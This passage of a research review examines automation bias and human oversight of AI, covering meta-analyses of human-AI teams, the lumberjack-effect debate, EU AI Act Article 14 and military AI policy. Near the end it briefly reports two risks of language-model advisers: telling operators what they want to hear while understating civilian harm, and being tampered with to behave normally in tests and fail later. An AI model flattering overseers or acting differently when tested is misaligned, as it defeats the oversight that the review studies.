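The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also selected an action. In those experiments, the correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch's team concluded that people should keep some role in choosing actions wherever a failure would be serious.

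Only two of those six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1.00, appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on little evidence. Both used engineering students and the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used in their study of checking. Ranks also omit the size of a difference, so −0.90 shows that the more automated group did worse fairly consistently in those two studies, but not by how much.

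The second row of the table covers only people who had to take over a task by hand after the automation stopped completely. A supervisor of an AI adviser more often faces a system that keeps running and gives a wrong answer. The review counted the errors people make in that situation, such as following bad advice, under awareness of the situation. In that category, four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found the reverse.

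Jamieson and Skraaning object that nearly all the participants were students. More basically, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that nobody can predict performance in a control room by extrapolating from small experiments. They later tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They put expert operators in a full-scale simulator with realistic control tasks and did not find the predicted trade-off.

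Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They argued that the simulation, measures and results were too limited to support such a strong conclusion. The title points to a real difficulty, because the theory predicts a trade-off. If extra automation doesn't help operators when it works, there is little reason to expect a larger loss when it fails. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms one by one and kept their sceptical conclusion.

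Neither side has enough evidence to settle this. The pooled experiments are reasonable evidence that the trade-off occurs among students in short simulations. Researchers would need several more studies, with professionals and with automation that clearly helps them until it fails, to tell whether experienced operators avoid the trade-off or whether one simulator study failed to produce it.

### Experts, practice and exposure to failure

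Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research without calculating an average. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Similarly, they concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

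The review's claim about instructions fits Skitka's experiments, in which ordering or prompting people to check had no effect. Its claim about training is true only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid after a lesson on automation bias. In the life-support simulations, people who had seen the aid fail during training also checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not.

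Ordinary practice with an aid probably has the opposite effect to seeing it fail. People who practise with an aid that is always right learn that checking it wastes time, however long they practise. Patriot crews before 2003 were in a similar position, since their training did not cover the system's known tendency to misclassify aircraft. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis showed people a failure during training, so its results describe supervisors who lacked the preparation most likely to help them.

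*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support systems made a wrong clinical judgment 26 per cent more likely. A doctor who would misjudge 20 of 100 cases alone would misjudge about 25 if the system gave wrong advice on all of them. The estimate leaves out the benefit of correct advice, so it cannot show whether the doctor would do better without the system. It also may not apply to other kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

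### People and AI against the better of the two

Most of these reviews compared people who had an aid with people who had none or less of one. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) also compared people using AI with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which is a harder standard to meet. They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 suitable experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 effect sizes.

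People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and that gain could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

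Whether the person or the AI performed better alone mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment in the review shows this contrast well because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
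| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be correct on about 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. People identifying birds with the AI's help came close to that limit, but those judging hotel reviews were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed, so the results depended heavily on this skill.

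The result agrees with the detection calculations and has the same limit, because an average score normally ignores how much harm each error does. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination if researchers measure the person and the AI imprecisely and then pick the higher score, since that score will sometimes be high by luck.

### Newer models

The 2024 review mostly covered AI that classified or predicted, from before large language models were in wide use. Its later studies were already less discouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain.

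The same three researchers have since pooled experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents will repeat the work as new papers appear.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
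| 95% confidence interval for the row above | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Effect sizes behind that comparison | 370 | 171 |

The newer review drew on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one, so the similar pattern is a real replication. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so there is no clear sign that the shortfall has grown or shrunk. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished.

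Using AI agents to read the papers adds a new source of error. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from a different company checked another 30. The model's decisions matched 90 per cent of those on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted numbers. The review accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it were probably much weaker than those in use by late 2026. If models keep improving at decision tasks and people keep the final say, the shortfall should grow unless people also get better at judging when to step in.

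One way to avoid that is to divide the work so that the person and the AI handle different parts. In the 2026 analysis, this was associated with better results on both comparisons. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had tried a division fixed in advance. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

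Reviews of health care reach similar conclusions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, which surveys earlier reviews, calls it rare for the pair to outperform both. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* examined 140 studies and found that most reported benefits, though they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

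### Conflicts with single experiments

The average benefit over people working alone matches Skitka's flight simulation and the knee-scan study, where people did better with an aid despite the new errors it caused. But *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described an exception, a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists by one standard measure, yet on average they gained nothing from its help because they gave its output too little weight. Warning them about overreliance could have led them to give it even less.

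Even the pooled reviews conflict on whether explanations help. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference to performance, while the 2026 review found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Neither finding shows that people became better at rejecting wrong answers, and Steyvers's experiments found that longer explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy. The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence, but a review that sorts experiments only by whether they included explanations cannot show this.

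The small groups in the 1993 gauge experiment left open whether people monitor a more reliable system less, and pooling has helped answer that question. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined studies of how people respond to alarms. The more accurate the alarms were, the more often people acted on them without first checking other information. People also checked less when no alarm sounded if the absence of an alarm was a better sign that nothing was wrong. This gives some support to Moray's defence of people who miss failures, although it doesn't show that people check reliable systems the right amount.

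Studies still disagree about when to show people the advice. In the meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. In ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that independent judgments with a tie-breaker beat showing people the advice before they decided. The two comparisons are not quite the same, since a hand-off has no third person to settle disagreements. A hospital choosing between these approaches would need a trial of all three arrangements with the same clinicians and scans.

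## What laws, military policy and AI research took from the older work

Laws and military policies on AI now tell organisations to guard against overreliance, and the people who wrote them could draw on decades of experiments about its causes and remedies. Sorting the older findings into three groups gives a rough idea of how much they used. A finding counts as passed on if a later document cites it or requires what it implies, as found again if the same result appears without the older source, and as dropped if neither is true.

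A missing citation is weak evidence that anyone forgot a finding, because laws seldom cite research and drafters may leave out results they know. A requirement that matches an old finding may come from common sense rather than from the research. The sample is also small, with four legal and policy texts and two recent papers, so a finding absent from all six may still be in use elsewhere.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

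The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight as they stood on 27 July 2026. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

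These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

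In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. As far as they know, no earlier EU law named any. The phrase was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, but the legislative history doesn't explain why. The European Parliament had referred in an opinion to experiments on people who trust AI more than their own judgment, but the final Act mentions no experiments.

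The Act's definition clearly covers someone who follows a wrong recommendation, but it fits less well when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Teaching people about automation bias is also a limited remedy, since Skitka's lesson on it did not help students notice these unflagged problems. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will only tell users that the bias exists. Such a notice would resemble Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which was ineffective.

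This duty falls on the supplier, who controls the system's design and instructions. But the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases each overseer handles and what other work they do. In the gauge experiments, people became complacent only when they had other tasks. The Act requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this implies a duty to deal with automation bias too, although the Act does not state one.

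Article 14 does not require anyone to give overseers feedback, test them with planted errors or measure how many errors they catch. Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless argue that its requirement for effective oversight provides a basis for some kind of check, because the requirement would mean nothing if nobody assessed whether the measures to raise awareness had worked.

A test with planted errors would also help a court decide whether automation bias had occurred. One bad approval is weak evidence of it, since an attentive reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors still misses three in ten. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the work as an experiment afterwards would usually cost too much, so courts would have to rely on experts to examine records such as the time of each approval. Those times can show that someone approved a long file in two seconds, but not that someone opened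 the evidence and failed to take it in, as some of Manzey's participants did. A test with ten planted errors would give stronger evidence, because the attentive reviewer would catch two or fewer only about once in 600 tests.

Because the Act names only overreliance, suppliers also have a reason to encourage people to object to the system's advice too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that suppliers could instead design for the lowest expected cost of error, which is how detection theory sets the best threshold. They add that the article does not require this.

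The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Suppose each reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong matches and objects to 10 per cent of right ones. If the two judge independently, they let through 9 per cent of wrong matches, compared with 30 per cent for one reviewer, but block 19 per cent of right matches instead of 10. The second reviewer adds much less if both tend to miss the same wrong matches, as Skitka's pairs seem to have missed the same events. The benefit of a second reviewer therefore depends largely on whether "separately" means that each person decides without knowing the other's answer.

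### Military policies

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. States should use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, also lists rigorous testing of the systems. Under the clause on automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues quote, people who use or approve military AI should be trained to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to use it and to reduce the risk of the bias.

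That clause addresses a real gap, as the training of Patriot crews showed. But an army could satisfy it with almost any course, and it sets no measure of whether the course worked. By 1987 the US Army had evidence that the kind of course matters. *Decision Making* (Decker and Riedel, 1987), an annotated bibliography for the Army Research Institute, summarised an experiment in which experienced agricultural judges received either a lecture or an interactive session with practice. The interactive session made their judgments more accurate and less affected by irrelevant information, and the benefit lasted.

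The United Nations talks in Geneva concern lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, the draft of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used "prevent and mitigate" instead. The change may have been tidying, but it removed "detect", the only verb that implied measurement. A state has to check people's decisions to detect the bias, but it can claim to be preventing it without any checks.

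The December draft tells states to test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and to train the operators, but it does not mention testing how well operators catch errors. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep a later draft's requirement that the weapons be adequately predictable and reliable. Parasuraman's participants missed the most failures when the automation's reliability was constant, so a state that achieves constant reliability in its weapons has more reason to test the people who watch them.

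The only feedback the December draft requires is that states investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war. Operators who hear only about such incidents will not learn which of their objections were needless.

The draft also defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. A decision aid such as Maven leaves the decision to strike to a person, so it seems to fall outside that definition. The clause on automation bias therefore doesn't cover the kind of system most of the older experiments studied.

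It is not binding either. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026 (UN transcript, 2026). In November, a conference of the states concerned failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled.

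The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers fully and partly autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, propose targets or rank courses of action. They blame this omission on a mistaken assumption that such systems preserve human judgment because they only inform the decision to use force. The older experiments had tested that assumption and found that many people followed bad advice even when they made the final decision.

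Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name an accountable person for each engagement, and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The evidence for the last two proposals is mixed at best. Accountability helped students but did not significantly help pilots, and orders to check every instruction failed in Skitka's experiment.

The memo also proposes keeping readable logs of the AI's reasoning and testing the systems in realistic simulated exercises. If the Pentagon planted errors in those exercises, it could measure how well operators caught them as well as how often the AI failed. The memo does not propose planting errors or measuring operators' detection rates in any other way.

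### Citations in two recent papers

Laux and Ruschemeier's paper and the study of West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues both cite a 2012 review in a medical informatics journal to define automation bias. Much of the early research was on aviation, but it reached these writers on law and international relations partly through medicine. Both papers also cite some of the original work. Kahn and colleagues list a 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka and a 1999 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Burdick. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the same team's work on accountability, along with Parasuraman and Manzey's review.

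Other results changed as later papers repeated them. Kahn and colleagues quote a second medical review, from 2016, which reported more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. They infer that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The 1993 gauge experiment, which they do not cite, does not support that inference, because it found no significant difference between constant high and constant low reliability. The inference may still be right for a different reason, since Schuler's pooled studies found that people check accurate alarms less.

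They similarly cite a 2024 policy paper that Kahn co-wrote for their claim that the Aegis system on USS Vincennes correctly identified the airliner, instead of the official investigation, which contradicts the claim. They cite Tolcott's 1992 retrospective only to support the point that technology is changing the conditions in which commanders decide, and they do not mention his finding of confirmation bias among Army analysts.

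AI researchers have also used the older theory directly, as the teams led by Langer and Chen did with signal detection theory.

### Eight findings compared

| Older finding | Result | Where it appears now |
|---|---|---|
| "Automation bias" as a name for following or waiting for a machine | Passed on | Article 14, the political declaration, the UN draft and both papers |
| Trust should match a system's real reliability | Passed on in substance | Duties to teach people a system's limits |
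| Right answers alone teach little in uncertain tasks | Dropped | None of the four texts or the two papers |
| Most of the gain from calibration feedback comes early | Passed on, but not to AI oversight | Short courses for intelligence analysts |
| People miss more failures when reliability is constant | Passed on in altered form | The study of West Point cadets |
| The meaning of an alarm depends on the base rate | Mostly dropped | AI Act documentation must give expected accuracy, but nobody has to use it this way |
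| Score decisions against an independent criterion | Found again | Legal research on how to prove automation bias |
| People overlook what a list leaves out | Concern found again, experiments dropped | Warnings that AI narrows a commander's choices |

West Point teaches "justified confidence", meaning that a cadet's expectation of a system's accuracy should match its actual accuracy. This is the same idea as calibrated trust, but Kahn and colleagues cite neither Muir's nor Lee and Moray's work on it. The laws have a similar requirement, that people understand a system's limits. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman wanted a more precise understanding, in which users know how often an aid is right in each situation they can recognise. The AI Act partly provides for this by requiring suppliers to document accuracy for particular groups of people. An overseer who sees those figures has some of the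 task information that improved judgment in the feedback experiments.

None of the four texts requires anyone to tell overseers whether their judgments were right, so the drafters had no reason to consider whether that feedback alone would be enough. Calibration training continues in courses such as the one Kelly and Mandel tested on Canadian analysts. The AI texts call for people to understand the machine's limits, but not to learn how far they can trust their own certainty.

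The AI Act makes suppliers document a system's expected overall accuracy. This gives the overseer a base rate for how often errors should occur, but the overseer still has to work out what that rate implies about a warning or a doubt. The same problem can affect newer aids. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined targeting system that gives a confidence level with each proposed target, much like the likelihood alarms of 1988. Suppose its designers set those levels using test cases in which half of the candidates were valid targets. If only one candidate in a hundred is valid in use, a stated confidence of 90 per cent corresponds to a real probability of about 8 per cent.

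Laux and Ruschemeier faced the problem of finding an independent criterion when they asked how a court could know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Under the Act, overseers appear to check a system's accuracy against the level its own supplier expects. The Navy's evaluation of its strike timing aid had the same weakness, because evaluators scored officers against the aid's own ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier add that judicial decisions have no correct answer outside the legal procedure. They reached this point through legal theory and Langer's work on fairness, without citing the Navy trials. The Navy's partial solution would still be useful, since several lawyers could decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendations.

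Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers the power to disregard, override or reverse an output. That power helps little when the system leaves the best candidate off a shortlist, because the overseer sees nothing to reverse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that military aids shape people's choices before people see them, but they offer no experimental evidence. Decker and Riedel had summarised such evidence for Army readers in 1987, in their entry on the fault-tree experiments.

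### Why some findings dropped out

Recent texts may omit the older work partly because much of it appeared outside journals. Decker and Riedel's bibliography includes technical reports, conference papers and even unpublished reports in progress. A lawyer who searched only academic journals would be unlikely to find the strike timing trial. But the bibliography also lists many journal articles, including the fault-tree study and an experiment on the effects of errors in feedback. Those findings are missing from the recent texts too, so the form of publication explains only part of the loss.

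The division between disciplines explains more. The findings that reached the laws and the cadet study came from research on automation, while those about feedback, calibration and omissions came from research on judgment. Someone who searches for "automation bias" will not find an experiment about reasons a car might fail to start. The two papers are weak evidence for this, since both are about automation bias and would be expected to cite research on it. But the AI Act is similarly selective, naming that bias and no other. Decker and Riedel included both kinds of research because they were writing for designers and evaluators of decision aids, who needed both.

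The end of the defence programmes probably mattered too, although there is little evidence for this. Decker and Riedel compiled their bibliography as part of a continuing Army programme at Fort Leavenworth, to help researchers build on earlier results, and such work stops without funding. But the fate of Hawley's 1992 warning about Patriot shows that funding and experienced staff did not guarantee that anyone used what was known.

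Some researchers may have left out older results because they reasonably doubted that experiments on narrow aids apply to language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failures that the older aids did not have. For example, a model's advice may match what operators want to hear and understate the likely harm to civilians, or someone may have tampered with the model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails later. The computer in the gauge experiment missed a set number of faults regardless of what its operator hoped to see. A language model's accuracy can also vary widely from task to task. It is unclear whether its users would become complacent, as people did when automation's reliability was constant, or stay alert, as they did when it varied.

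Base rates and independent scoring still matter despite this doubt. A warning about a rare event is often false, whether it comes from a radar or a language model, and a person's agreement with an adviser does not show that the adviser is right.

The drafters may also have left out details on purpose. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that a law requiring the same measures for every use of AI would miss important differences between uses. They want the technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias instead. Most of those standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so the standards bodies have time to add a test with planted errors before the rules for high-risk systems apply.
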